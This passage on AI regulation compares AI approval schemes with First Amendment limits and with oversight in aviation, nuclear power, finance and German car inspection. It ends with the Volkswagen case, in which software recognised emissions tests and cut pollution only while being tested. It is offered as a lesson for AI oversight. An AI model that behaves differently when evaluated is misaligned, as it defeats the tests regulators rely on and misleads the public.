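American AI regulators may also face a free-speech objection that rarely arises over drug safety. The Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI approval agency to punish companies the government dislikes, and thinks the danger is greater for products that can create expressive content. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that even if the First Amendment protects language models, approval procedures can give developers enough legal protection. The US restrictions of June 2026 lacked such procedures. A rule about breaking into networks would be easier to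 defend in court than one about a model's opinions.

Other industries may be better guides to parts of the system. Aviation has exact requirements and, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* explains, separate approvals for a design and for manufacturing copies of it. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model and then check that each hosted version has the approved tools and safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses nuclear plants as a model. Their operators have to present a safety case before they build, which suits the gates on training and internal use. Financial regulation is more relevant to failures that spread between companies, and Stein told Hendrix that he was studying it for that reason. Dunlop pointed to Germany's car industry and its independent inspectors. Yet Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software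 that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Outside researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on the road.
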